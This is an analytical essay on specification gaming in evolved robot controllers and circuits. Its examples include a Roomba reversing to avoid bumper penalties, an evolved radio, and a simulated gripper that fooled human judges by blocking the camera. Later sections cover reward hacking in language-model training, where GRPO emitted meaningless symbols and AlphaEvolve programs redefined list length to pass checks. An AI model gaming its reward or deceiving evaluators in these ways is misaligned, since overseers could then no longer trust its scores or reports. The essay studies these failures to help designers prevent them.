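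1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

Let *q* be one in a million. A search of 250,000 trials, about as many as Adrian Thompson used to evolve his circuit, then has a 22% chance of a hit. A robot that runs one-minute trials day and night for a year completes 525,600 trials and has a 41% chance. If the robot has other work and practises for only two hours a day, it completes 43,800 trials in a year and has a 4% chance. At that rate, it would need almost 23 years to run a million trials.

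At a thousand trials per second, a simulation can run a hundred million in 28 hours, whereas one robot running one-minute trials would need 190 years. Over that many trials, the simulation should hit the same loophole about a hundred times. Nobody knows *q* for any real score, so the table also covers loopholes a hundred times more common and a hundred times rarer.

| Trials | *q* = 1 in 10,000 | *q* = 1 in a million | *q* = 1 in 100 million |
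|---|---|---|---|
| 43,800 (two hours a day for a year) | 99% | 4% | 0.04% |
| 250,000 | over 99.9% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 525,600 (day and night for a year) | over 99.9% | 41% | 0.5% |
| 100 million (simulation) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

Most of the catalogued cases come from simulations, so the catalogues may include many loopholes that a single robot would never find. The robot's slow trials don't protect against the common loopholes, though.

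They also protect the owner of one robot far better than the manufacturer of many. If 10,000 devices each search separately for two hours a day, about 430 of them will find the one-in-a-million loophole within a year. Together they run 438 million trials, more than the simulation. The manufacturer should therefore expect some failures that never appeared in a year of testing on a few prototypes. If the devices also exchange controllers, as in embodied evolution, a controller that exploits the loophole can spread from one device to others.

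A device may also stop searching early. *CLAN*, the Raspberry Pi project, proposed evolving only until a controller reaches the desired score. Suppose each candidate has a chance *p* of reaching that score by doing the task as intended and a chance *q* of reaching it through the loophole. The search finds the loophole first with probability *q* / (*p* + *q*), however long it takes. If intended solutions are a hundred times more common, about 1% of completed searches end in gaming, and each new search carries the same risk. That risk depends mostly on how hard the task is relative to the loophole, so a hard task with an easy loophole is risky even on a slow device.

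### Search that follows a slope

Most of the candidates evolution tries are altered copies of ones that scored well, so it does not search blindly. In *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms*, Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021) explain this with a fitness landscape, in which each place is a possible solution and its height is the score. They compare the population to hikers who see only the ground around them, share what they find and look for the highest mountain. The hikers' search is easier on a smooth landscape with a single peak than on one with many separate peaks.

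A search can find a loophole far sooner than the lottery model predicts if partial progress toward it raises the score. Suppose the loophole requires 20 on-off settings to be right. A random guess gets them all right about once in a million tries. But if each correct setting adds a little to the score, a search that starts with all 20 wrong, flips one at random in each trial and keeps every improvement needs about 72 trials on average, or a little over an hour at one minute per trial.

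The weeding robot's loophole probably has such a slope. A blade that sits slightly too low scrapes some soil and draws slightly more current, so each generation can press deeper than the last. Sims's falling creatures had one too, because a slightly taller body falls slightly faster.

Guided search can also delay the discovery of a loophole. Once the population has gathered around controllers that do the intended task well, most new candidates resemble them, so the search tries an isolated loophole elsewhere less often than blind sampling would. If partial steps toward the loophole lower the score, selection removes the controllers that take them.

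Once one controller finds an exploit, selection spreads it quickly. Samajdar and colleagues found that the best parent in each generation typically contributed to about 20 children, and on the pole-balancing and lunar-landing tasks to as many as 80 out of 150. Suppose instead that the 15 best controllers have ten children each, and that mutation never breaks the exploit. One controller with the exploit becomes ten, then a hundred, then the whole population of 150. Those three generations take seven and a half hours of one-minute trials. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns of the same takeover when evolution works on programs written by language models. Its remedy is to have a separate AI agent inspect each high-scoring program and bar suspicious ones from becoming parents, which needs far more computing power than a small robot has.

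### What a small network can express

Whether a score has a loophole depends partly on the controllers available. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) restates a precise definition by Skalse and others. A score is "hackable" relative to a set of controllers if the set contains two controllers *A* and *B* such that *B* gets the higher score but *A* does the task better. The same score is not hackable relative to a set with no such pair. The definition is broad, since even a trivial reversal between two mediocre controllers satisfies it, and it doesn't address whether a search would find *B*.

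A small network without memory gives the same output whenever its sensors read the same, so it cannot carry out exploits that depend on counting or on waiting for the right moment. But many exploits are simpler than the intended task. Pressing a blade into the soil needs only one constant output, whereas telling a weed from a lettuce needs a much more complex network. Samajdar and colleagues started their networks with every connection weight at zero, so the first controllers ignored their sensors and were already close to exploits that need no sensing.

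The lottery's *q* depends on the share of possible controllers that show the behaviour. Suppose an exploit works whenever certain weights each fall within a particular tenth of their range. If it depends on six weights, one random network in a million has it. If it depends on two, one in a hundred does, and the first generation of 150 will probably include one. A large network can express more exploits, but an elaborate exploit may be so rare among the possible controllers that selection would find it only by following a slope.

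Evolution can find far more loopholes when the candidates are whole computer programs. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model rewrites the code and evolution selects among the versions. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that gaming is a frequent failure there, even though an AI critic looks for likely loopholes before each run. One user found that the system had created a new type of list and redefined what its length meant. Random changes to a robot controller's weights could not produce this. *SpecBench* (2026), which tested three ways of organising a search by coding agents, found that the choice of search algorithm affected gaming less than the capability of the underlying model did.

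### Evolution compared with gradient methods

Small devices can now run backpropagation as well as evolution, so a designer might want to know which exploits a faulty score more readily. The closest comparison comes from fine-tuning large language models, in which researchers adjust an existing model to raise a score.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, rewarded a model with seven billion weights for giving short answers. The score depended only on the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one, such as "Red" for a request to name a primary colour. Nothing in it checked whether the answer was right. They trained the model by two methods, with four runs of 1,000 rounds at each setting:

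- GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a gradient method, generates a group of answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.
- The evolution strategy makes 30 copies of the model, adds random noise to all their weights, scores them, and shifts the original toward the copies that did well.

GRPO sometimes gamed the score by answering with a few meaningless symbols when the penalty for drifting from the original model was zero or very small. Larger penalties prevented this. The evolution strategy had no such penalty and did not game the score, though it reached average scores of 0.89 and 0.92. Excluding the gaming runs, the two GRPO settings that produced gaming averaged 0.87.

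Qiu and colleagues suggest that the evolution strategy has trouble using loopholes because it selects for a whole neighbourhood of similar models. If an exploit works only at very precise weights, most of the noisy copies lose it. GRPO makes a random choice at every word, which gives it many chances to stumble on one rewarded symbol. The researchers acknowledge that this explanation still needs direct evidence. They tested only one model and one faulty score, and they report only that GRPO "sometimes" gamed the score.

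The result may not carry over to a robot that uses NEAT. The evolution strategy keeps only a blend of its 30 copies, whereas many other evolutionary algorithms pass their best individuals on unchanged. Under those algorithms, a controller survives as long as it keeps scoring well, even if very small changes to its weights would ruin its score. Noise also would not protect against a loophole that still works after small changes to the weights, such as keeping a blade pressed into the soil.

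Gradient methods can exploit a faulty score quickly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used GRPO to train a language model against an automatic checker that accepted some wrong answers. The share of answers accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern. Each run sampled only 320 answers, and a robot practising for two hours a day would complete that many one-minute trials in under three days. However, training did not have to discover a rare exploit, because about 39% of the model's answers already exploited the checker before training began.

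The outcome also varies among gradient methods. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared three on models that handle both images and text. GRPO was the most resistant to gaming overall, with gaming rates of 48–53%, which the study attributes to its slower learning. DAPO was much less resistant than GRPO on the smaller model and about as resistant on the larger one. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), plain gradient descent raised the share of gaming answers from 5% to 100% when all the questions shared one set of weights, but the share stayed below its starting level when each question had its own set.

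Evolution might also seem less prone to specification gaming only because it searches less effectively. *EvoRL* (2025), a software framework that combines evolution with reinforcement learning, notes that evolutionary algorithms usually perform worse than the best gradient methods. Weaker search would not explain the result of Qiu and colleagues, whose evolution strategy scored as high as GRPO. *EvoRL* also states that evolving populations cope better with deceptive rewards, where scores must get worse before a good solution can be reached. The same ability could let a population reach a loophole that gradient methods would miss because scores drop along the way.

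## Evolution on physical hardware

Premise 4 is that real physics and field conditions do not remove the loopholes. It would be false if every exploit needed a faulty simulator, as the one in Cheney's soft robots did. A device that scored its candidates on its own hardware, a method called intrinsic evaluation, would then be safe from exploits. Since the mid-1990s, a few groups have evolved circuits and robot controllers this way, and their experiments most closely resemble learning on a device in the field.

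Much of this work uses field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose internal wiring changes when a computer loads a new file of bits. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands argued in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* for evolving such hardware directly. To predict what a complicated circuit will do, human designers have to split it into modules that barely affect one another, and they usually synchronise every part to a central clock. An evolutionary algorithm only compares how well circuits perform, so it needs neither constraint. As a demonstration, they evolved a small circuit that turned the echoes from two sonars directly into pulses for two motors. It kept a real robot away from walls, even when one bit of the circuit's memory was stuck at a fixed value.

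### A circuit that tells two tones apart

The best-known experiment of this kind followed soon afterwards. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a 10 × 10 corner of a 64 × 64-cell chip. Each cell could compute a simple logical function of the signals from its four neighbours, and 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, set all the functions and connections. The circuit had to distinguish two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

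The task would have been trivial with a clock or a capacitor to time the waves, but Thompson allowed neither. A cell passes a signal on within a few nanoseconds, and the waves' periods were about 100,000 times longer, so many people thought the task was impossible.

He started with 50 random strings of bits. In each generation, the algorithm copied the best string unchanged and filled the other 49 places by breeding, with a preference for high-ranking parents. For each trial, a desktop computer loaded one string into the chip and played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone. It reshuffled the bursts for each trial, so no circuit could exploit a fixed order the way Ellefsen's networks exploited the alternation of food and poison. A trial took five seconds, and 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

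An analogue integrator, a small circuit that adds up voltage over time, measured the output during each burst. If *i* is the integrator's reading at the end of a burst, then

score = 1/10 × | *k*₁ × (sum of *i* over the 1 kHz bursts) − *k*₂ × (sum of *i* over the 10 kHz bursts) |.

The score is highest when the output stays high through one tone and low through the other. Because the score uses an absolute value, either tone can be the one with high output.

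The calibration constants, *k*₁ = 1/30,730.746 and *k*₂ = 1/30,527.973, corrected a bias in the integrator. A circuit that copies its input to its output is high half the time for either tone, so it should score zero. But the constants imply that the integrator's reading was about 0.7% higher for a copied 1 kHz wave than for a copied 10 kHz wave. With both constants set to 1, this difference gave copying circuits a score above zero, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson therefore measured the effect and chose constants that gave copying a score of zero.

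The uncalibrated score had a small loophole. The copying circuits ran on real hardware and earned their points from an error of only 0.7% in the measuring instrument. Many cheap robot sensors would have larger errors.

An earlier version of the score had failed for a different reason. It recorded only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 0 from a 1, so small improvements did not raise the score and could not guide the search.

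With the final score, the best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. By generation 220, the best one was mostly copying its input. At generation 2,800, the only visible defect was rapid flickering during the 10 kHz tone, and the last rare spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The intermediate waveforms would have looked absurd to a digital designer. The cells were logic gates, but a gate is a small group of transistors, and the evolved circuit used whatever those transistors did when connected in unusual ways.

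### What the circuit depended on

To see how the finished circuit worked, Thompson traced every wired path that led to the output and found that only about half of the cells and wires could affect the output. He then wrote a program that held cells at a constant value, one after another, and kept each change that did not worsen the circuit's performance. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed.

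Some of the 32 cells had no wired path to the output. Holding one of them constant badly damaged the circuit's performance, although no neighbouring cell used that cell's result. He suggested that they acted on their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

The circuit's timing also depended entirely on the electrical properties of its parts, which vary with temperature. During evolution the chip had been at 31.2 ± 5 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool, breezy evening. At each extreme, the output for one of the tones flipped to the wrong value a small fraction of the time. The catalogue of 32 anecdotes describes the circuit as working only in the laboratory's temperature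 conditions, which makes the dependence sound stricter than it was in these tests.

He also loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score there, but another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, or about seven hours of trials, the population had recovered completely. When he moved this new population back to the old corner, the best circuit again got worse, and another worked perfectly.

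Thompson did not test the circuit on a second chip, but he expected that it might fail there because no two chips have exactly the same delays and capacitances. He proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, taken from separate batches and kept at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring each candidate on its performance across all of them.

None of this is specification gaming, because the finished circuit told the two tones apart, as he had asked, and kept doing so as long as conditions stayed close to those in which it evolved.

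### The evolved radio

Paul Layzell wanted a better research tool than a commercial chip, because researchers cannot choose the chip's basic components and can hardly reach its interior with test equipment. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) presents a board that lets researchers plug in whatever components they like and let evolution connect them through a triangular grid of electronic switches.

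In 2002 Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, described an attempt to evolve an oscillator on this board, a circuit that produces a regular wave without any input. They gave the algorithm ten transistors and a target of 25 kHz. Oscillators normally keep time with a capacitor, and the board had none. The score was

score = *a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − | *f*target − *f* |),

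where *a* is the strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency, *f*min and *f*max are the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and *k* is a constant. The long term is largest when the frequency is both steady and on target. The *a* in front gave credit for any output at all, even noise. Layzell had found this necessary because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a score for oscillation alone gave the search nowhere to start.

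A circuit got only the *a* at or below 60 Hz. The experimenters set this limit to exclude the hum of the British mains supply, which is at 50 Hz. So they had realised that a circuit might pick up a signal from its surroundings, and had blocked the one they thought of.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored highly, but on an oscilloscope the researchers saw only a weak signal whose frequency changed rapidly. These circuits seemed to be amplifying radio waves from the desktop computers in the laboratory. The copper tracks on the board, connected to an open switch, served as an aerial.

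In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when somebody brought a hand close and fell again if that person was earthed. This confirmed that the circuits had the extremely high input resistance that such an aerial requires.

The radios scored well because the score was based on 20 samples taken over two milliseconds, only 50 cycles at 25 kHz, and the radio signals were steady enough for that long. Bird and Layzell do not say how many of the ten unsuccessful runs ended in a radio, so the experiment shows only that at most half of all runs did.

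The radio is a clear case of gaming on physical hardware, since it earned a high score but was not an oscillator. It is missing from the catalogue of 32 anecdotes but appears in a sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 26 anecdotes from across machine learning. *AI Finds A Way* notes that this kind of cheating was possible only because the circuits evolved in the real world, and classifies the case as a weakness in the environment rather than a fault in the score. That seems to understate the score's role, because the exploit needed both the nearby computers and a score that gave credit for noise and checked for steadiness only briefly.

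Bird and Layzell explain why no ordinary simulation could have produced this circuit. A programmer must decide in advance which outside influences can affect a simulated circuit, and nobody includes radio waves from across the room. When they simulated a successful oscillator with all the stray capacitance they expected, the simulation still failed to oscillate. Moving from simulation to hardware therefore removes the simulator's errors but also exposes the search to influences that nobody has listed.

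Some of these influences affected circuits that did their task properly. In earlier experiments, some of Layzell's circuits stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to check them, because current had been leaking to earth through it. Some of the new oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, although the laboratory had good power supplies and filters. Reloading the circuit made it work again with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30%.

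### Robots that spin towards a lamp

A controller for a moving robot is closer to the case in question than a circuit on a bench. In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) put eight small robots in a pen of 130 by 200 cm, where they had to reach a lamp in the middle from wherever they were. Each robot detected its arrival using an infrared beacon above the lamp, and arriving raised its "energy", a number that served as its score. Robots with more energy broadcast their settings more often and were less likely to accept settings from others.

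Each time a robot reached the lamp, a built-in program drove it to a random place at the edge of the pen. Without this program, a robot could have stayed under the lamp and kept collecting energy.

Each controller was a network with four weights and a one-bit input, which indicated whether the left or the right light sensor was brighter. Each weight was a whole number from −8 to 7, which allows 65,536 different controllers. Because the input has only two values, each controller has only two movements and switches between them when the brighter side changes.

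Watson and colleagues also designed a controller by hand. It made the robot curve left or right, depending on which sensor received more light, and the robot weaved towards the lamp in a fairly direct line. Many of the evolved robots instead kept turning in one direction, tightening or widening the curve, so they approached the lamp in loops. Others reversed on a small arc to correct their heading, and a few drove to the lamp entirely backwards. Over 140 minutes, the evolved robots came to reach the lamp more often than those with the hand-designed controller. With six runs of each, a statistical test gave a probability of 0.935 that evolution did better, just short of the usual 95% standard.

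The robots read their light sensors only at fairly long intervals. At full speed, a swaggering robot often travelled too far before it detected that the lamp was now on its other side, and sometimes it missed the lamp completely. The hand-designed controller therefore had to run below the motors' top speed. Looping robots could go faster, although looping looks wasteful. Looping may also be easier to find, because it may make up a larger share of the 65,536 controllers, and it may cope better with collisions and with differences between robots.

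In 2002, Watson and colleagues listed these as hypotheses for future study. The catalogue of 32 anecdotes later presented several of them as findings: that spinning takes up a very large part of the search space, tolerates hardware differences better and gets stuck in corners less often. Swaggering, by contrast, needs a delicate balance between two slight turns in opposite directions, so it is plausible that few combinations of weights produce it.

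The score counted arrivals at the lamp, which was what the researchers wanted, so the robots were not gaming it. Their odd route was probably the better one for those motors and sensors. Anyone who judged the robots by how sensible they looked would have rejected a good controller.

### Recent experiments on modern chips

This line of research nearly died out when Xilinx stopped making the chip that Thompson had used. Its newer chips, like those of its competitors, had secret configuration formats, so researchers could no longer evolve the configuration bits directly. Interest revived after hobbyists worked out the format of the iCE40, a cheap, low-power chip made by Lattice, and presented it at a hackers' congress in Hamburg in 2015.

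Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator with a given frequency on an FPGA. A small processor counted how often the output rose past 2 volts within one second, and the score was the inverse of the difference between this count and the target. After about 75 generations, the best circuit had a perfect score. On an oscilloscope, its output was a constant high voltage with irregular dips. The processor counted each recovery from a dip as a pulse, and the count matched the target in the trial that earned the top score. When the researchers kept measuring, the frequency strayed by as much as 100 Hz to either side of the target.

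They write that the circuit still completes the task, which is true if the task is to produce a certain number of pulses per second. But the score did not depend on the spacing of the pulses, so anyone who wanted an oscillator to keep time would call this gaming. They suggest that a one-second count may be too short to enforce a regular rhythm.

Whitley and colleagues also loaded the evolved circuit into three other chips of the same model, a test Thompson had left out. Two gave no measurable output, and the third produced a stronger signal at a different frequency, about 30 kHz. On the original chip, heating to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output dropped to zero, and normal behaviour returned as the chip cooled. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the circuit gave no output for several minutes, until it had nearly warmed up again. Even a simple oscillator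 they designed by hand varied by nearly 6% across four chips, from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz.

*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported a successful repeat of Thompson's tone experiment on an iCE40, with over 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as earlier approaches. Norman-Tenazas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits*, achieved a still higher rate on a hobbyist board with a newer Xilinx chip. They fixed the wiring of 100 logic elements at random and evolved only each element's function. The task was to recognise handwritten digits reduced to 32 bits. A population of 100 circuits evolved for 10,000 generations in several hours, and accuracy rose to almost 60%, compared with about 31% for an unevolved circuit whose output went to a trained classifier.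 A conventional network could reach at most about 87% on the same reduced images.

That is a million trials in an afternoon or so, four times as many as Thompson ran in two to three weeks. A circuit can finish a trial in about a millisecond, so such a device can satisfy premise 3, that the search is large enough, much more easily than a robot can.

The same circuits could also learn to repeat a stream of bits with a delay of three steps, though they had no memory. The delay came from capacitance and from the time signals take to travel through the chip. Norman-Tenazas and colleagues report no gaming. Their score for the digits was the share of images labelled correctly, which is hard to game. They also do not report testing the evolved circuits on a second board or at other temperatures, where the iCE40 results suggest the circuits might do badly.

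### Gaming and dependence on local conditions

These stories involve two different faults, though people often tell them together as examples of evolution exploiting physics. A controller can game its score, which means it scores highly while failing at the intended task. It can also depend on local conditions, so that it does the task but fails when those conditions change. A case can involve one of these faults, both or neither.

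| Case | Did it do the intended task? | What it relied on | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's finished circuit | Yes | Stray electrical effects on one chip near 31 °C | Dependence |
| His copying circuits, before calibration | No | A 0.7% error in the integrator | Gaming |
| The radio | No | Nearby computers and a two-millisecond test | Gaming and dependence |
| The soldering-iron oscillators | Yes | Small disturbances in the power supply | Dependence |
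| The looping robots | Yes | Nothing unusual that anyone has identified | Unexpected solution |
| The pulse circuit of Whitley and colleagues | Partly | A count that ignored spacing, and one particular chip | Arguably gaming, and dependence |

If a controller depends on the place or temperature in which it evolved, its score should drop when the device moves or the temperature changes. A robot whose controller relies on the warmth of its shed will do worse on a frosty morning, and a relearning threshold like the one proposed for CLAN would then restart evolution. Recovery may be quick if the old population is still in memory. Thompson's recovery took 5,000 trials, but at a minute per trial a robot would need three and a half days, and the frost may be gone by then. A device in a changeable climate could spend much of its time relearning.

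Varied conditions during evolution should help a controller keep working when conditions change. Thompson's circuit tolerated the whole ten-degree range its ancestors had experienced, and his plan for ten chips would have applied the same idea to voltages and manufacturing differences. A device that keeps evolving while it travels encounters some of this variety automatically, unlike one that evolves in a single place, stops once it reaches the desired score and then moves. Watson and colleagues similarly warn that if robots will work somewhere other than where they evolved, researchers still have to identify what differs between the two places.

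Specification gaming may survive when a device moves to a new place. If the loophole is in the device itself, such as an error in its own voltmeter, it moves with the device, and the score stays high. The radio's loophole depended on the room. In an open field, the radio would have lost its signal and its score, and it would have started to search again. Moving a device therefore removes exploits that need a particular place, but not portable ones such as the weeding robot's.

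Exchanging controllers between devices, as in embodied evolution, similarly filters out controllers that rely on a peculiarity of one body. They will score badly in the next body, as the evolved oscillator did on three other chips. The exchange will not filter out an exploit that works in every body.

Most proposed devices would be much less sensitive than these circuits. The computers in CLAN and the GeneSys chip run their neural networks on clocked digital hardware, which manufacturers design to give the same answer on every copy and at any temperature in its rated range. Unwired cells cannot influence a calculation on such hardware, and a network cannot turn a circuit board into an aerial. But the network still uses physical sensors and motors, and it can come to depend on a sensor that picks up interference or a motor that pulls to one side.

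Real physics does not remove loopholes in general, so that half of premise 4 holds. The evidence is thin, consisting of one clear case, one small one that a careful experimenter closed, and one that depends on what counts as an oscillator. All three come from circuits on a laboratory bench, and none from a robot. In each case, the circuits scored points through a flaw in the measurement. The integrator measured one frequency incorrectly, the oscillator test sampled for only two milliseconds, and the pulse counter did not account for the spacing of the pulses. In all three cases, the researchers could look at the output itself on a separate instrument, an oscilloscope.

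## Reward that the device measures for itself

Premise 2 is that the score of a deployed device has loopholes. A simulator keeps an exact record of where everything is, so a program can calculate the score from that record. A robot in the field must calculate its score from its own sensors, counters and clocks, any of which can be wrong. In *Metasensor*, Braccini (2025) scored a simulated robot partly on its speed and heading, taken directly from the simulator, and noted that a real robot would need an extra position sensor such as GPS. GPS readings drift even when the receiver is still, so the same score on a real machine could credit a parked robot with some movement.

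### From a bump to a stored score

A robot cleaner might lose points for hitting furniture. When it hits a chair leg, the bumper closes a switch and a counter goes up by one. At the end of the trial, the device uses a formula to combine the number of bumps with the distance driven, and stores the result with the controller that produced it.

The sensor may miss the event it is meant to detect, or react to something else. The blog post *my robot vacuum cleaner is afraid of sunshine* (2021) describes a £130 cleaner that stopped in a patch of sunlight while its app reported "Cliff is abnormal". It started again when its owner nudged it into the shade, and it sometimes followed the edge of a shadow as if it were a wall. Cliff sensors usually shine infrared light at the floor and check for a reflection, so the sunlight probably swamped the signal. This cleaner was not learning from its readings.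 If a cleaner lost points for every cliff warning, controllers that avoided sunny floors would score higher even though they left those floors dirty.

The programmer then has to decide what counts as one event. If the robot keeps pushing against a wall, the switch stays closed, and the counter may add one bump in total or one every second, depending on the program. A soccer robot in Krakovna's list, which earned points for touching the ball, learned to vibrate against it to touch it as fast as possible. The device usually measures distance by counting wheel turns, so a wheel that spins on the spot adds metres that the robot hasn't travelled. Scores per minute also depend on a clock. On a chip whose timer stops in sleep mode, a controller that slept between short bursts of driving would seem faster than it was.

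The formula can reward the wrong behavior even when every number in it is right. Dharna and colleagues describe programs that fought battles in the video game StarCraft II and earned points for damaging enemy units. Some units had shields that grew back. The programs let these shields recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the units.

A mistake in the formula can do even more harm. Braccini's robot had to avoid certain areas, but the published formula multiplies the robot's points by 1 inside them and by 0 outside. A search that maximised this formula would drive the robot into those areas. The simulated robots did learn to avoid them, so the mistake is presumably only in the printed version.

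Finally, errors can arise when the device calculates and stores the score. Feldt's braking controllers scored well because of an arithmetic error, and a device that loses power after saving a new controller but before saving its score might leave the new controller paired with an old score.

### The Roomba that drove backwards

The best-known case of a real robot gaming its own sensors involves a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. The original account is a single tweet by a user called Custard Smingleigh, posted in November 2018 according to the number in its address. Smingleigh connected a neural network to the Roomba, rewarded speed and penalised contact with the bumper sensors, hoping it would learn to get around without hitting things. It learned to drive in reverse "because there are no bumpers on the back".

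Krakovna's list, in the copy titled *Specification Gaming Examples*, quotes the tweet and credits a Tumblr blog that had reposted it. The story is first-hand but hard to check, because the entry gives no video or paper. Smingleigh does not name the learning algorithm or give figures for how long training took or how often the robot hit things in reverse. The story is believable, since it requires only a gap in the bumpers and a network that can run the wheels backwards, but it is weak evidence for anything more precise.

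A line-following robot provides better evidence. Vamplew (2004), in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, ran Sarsa on board an autonomous robot built from a Lego kit. Sarsa is a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation and revises the estimate after every step.

According to Krakovna's list, which credits Vamplew himself for the example, the robot could turn left, turn right or move forward, and earned rewards for staying on the track. It learned to alternate left and right turns, which moved it backwards along a straight section, so it did not have to follow a curve. Presumably each turn ran one wheel in reverse. The robot really was on the track, so its sensors were not at fault. The formula rewarded staying on the track but not progress along it. The learning also ran on the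 robot itself, as it would on the devices discussed here.

### The gripper that only appeared to grasp

Krakovna and colleagues describe the grasping robot that fooled its human judges as having a simulated hand, not a physical one. It is a different robot from the arm with the disabled gripper. It comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which replaced the written score with human judgement. People watched pairs of short clips of the robot and chose the better clip in each pair. A program learned from these choices to predict which behaviour people would prefer, and reinforcement learning then maximised the predicted preference. People had to judge less than 1% of the robot's interactions with its surroundings, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach some complex behaviours.

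The grasping robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to be holding the object from the camera's position. OpenAI's *learning from human preferences* says the team dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth. A real robot arm that checked its grip with one fixed camera would have the same weakness, whether a person or a program judged the picture.

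In another entry in Krakovna's list, no human judged whether a robot arm had succeeded. Researchers trained an image classifier to recognise when the arm had pushed a green object onto a red marker, and used the classifier's estimated probability of success as the reward. The arm learned an odd movement that got a probability of 1.0 even though the object was not on the marker. The classifier's training data had not included that kind of failure. The entry doesn't specify whether the arm was real or simulated.

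| Case | Robot | Learning method | What was wrong with the score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roomba | Real | Neural network trained by reward, algorithm not named | No sensor at the back | One tweet |
| Line follower | Real | Sarsa, a form of reinforcement learning | The formula left out progress | A named researcher, who also published a paper on the robot |
| Gripper | Simulated | Reinforcement learning from human preferences | One camera angle | The researchers' own account, with an animation |

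None of the three robots is known to have used evolution, so there is still no well-documented case of a real robot that gamed its score through evolution. The loophole is in the score, though, and the learning method only affects whether the robot finds it. Evolution would easily find the Roomba's loophole. If the first generation contained 150 random networks and each wheel were equally likely to run forwards or backwards, about 37 of the networks would drive in reverse before selection began.

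Documented cases of specification gaming on real robots from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Dharna and colleagues, in their 2026 catalogue, chose the evolved radio from 2002 as their example from the physical world. But researchers are still building robots that measure their own reward. Wuoti (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning based positive phototaxis of mobile robot with minimal sensing*, taught a mobile robot to move towards light and used a single sensor to track the reward. This keeps the robot simple and cheap, but a robot with only one sensor cannot check its readings against those of another sensor.

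### Whether a simple task is safe

Krakovna and colleagues attribute simulator exploits to the designer's false assumptions rather than to the bugs, and they also give an example that involves no bug. A robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face once the arm had let go. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it, which raised the bottom face.

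The same score would fail on a real table, because turning a real block upside down also raises its bottom face. The designers had assumed, probably without noticing, that the block would stay upright. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller score would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

If they are right, false assumptions about the task survive the move from simulation to the field, and new ones about sensors join them.

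Their argument also suggests an objection. They expect designers to make more false assumptions as tasks become too complex to consider in every detail. Many small devices have simple tasks, so a careful designer might be able to list and check every assumption. For example, a solar panel that tilts itself might score each controller by the charge added to its battery, minus what the tilting motor used. The owner wants charge, so a controller that gets more of it by moving strangely has still done its job. The designer mainly has to make sure that the meter is accurate.

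Vamplew's robot went backwards even though none of its three actions was "reverse", which shows that a reasonable assumption can be false even in a simple task. Dharna and colleagues say that experienced developers expect most reward functions to have loopholes and advise distrusting a new one even after extensive testing. But much of that experience comes from video games and simulators, so it applies less directly to a solar panel.

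Premise 2 is therefore plausible for many devices but not for all. A score is most likely to have loopholes when it stands in for something the device cannot measure, such as dead weeds or a clean floor. The solar panel measures almost exactly what its owner wants. The walking robot in the CLAN proposal is in between, because the distance it covers is close to what its owner wants, but the robot has to estimate that distance.

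### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a robot cleaner has a bumper only at the front, and its designer scores each trial as follows:

score = metres driven − 2 × recorded bumps.

The designer wants a robot that covers the floor quickly without damaging the furniture. The table compares four ways of driving, first with the front bumper alone and then with a second bumper at the back.

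| Behaviour | Metres | Actual bumps | Score with front bumper only | Score with both bumpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast forward driving | 10 | 4 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 2 |
| Careful forward driving | 7 | 1 | 7 − 2 = 5 | 5 |
| Fast reverse driving | 10 | 4, all at the back | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Circling on open floor | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

When the robot has only the front bumper, fast reverse driving wins with a score of 10, although the intended penalty would reduce that to 2. The designer might respond to the damaged furniture by raising the penalty from 2 points to 5, but this would increase the advantage of reversing. Careful driving would then score 2 and fast forward driving −10, while fast reverse driving would still score 10, because the robot records none of the bumps it makes in reverse.

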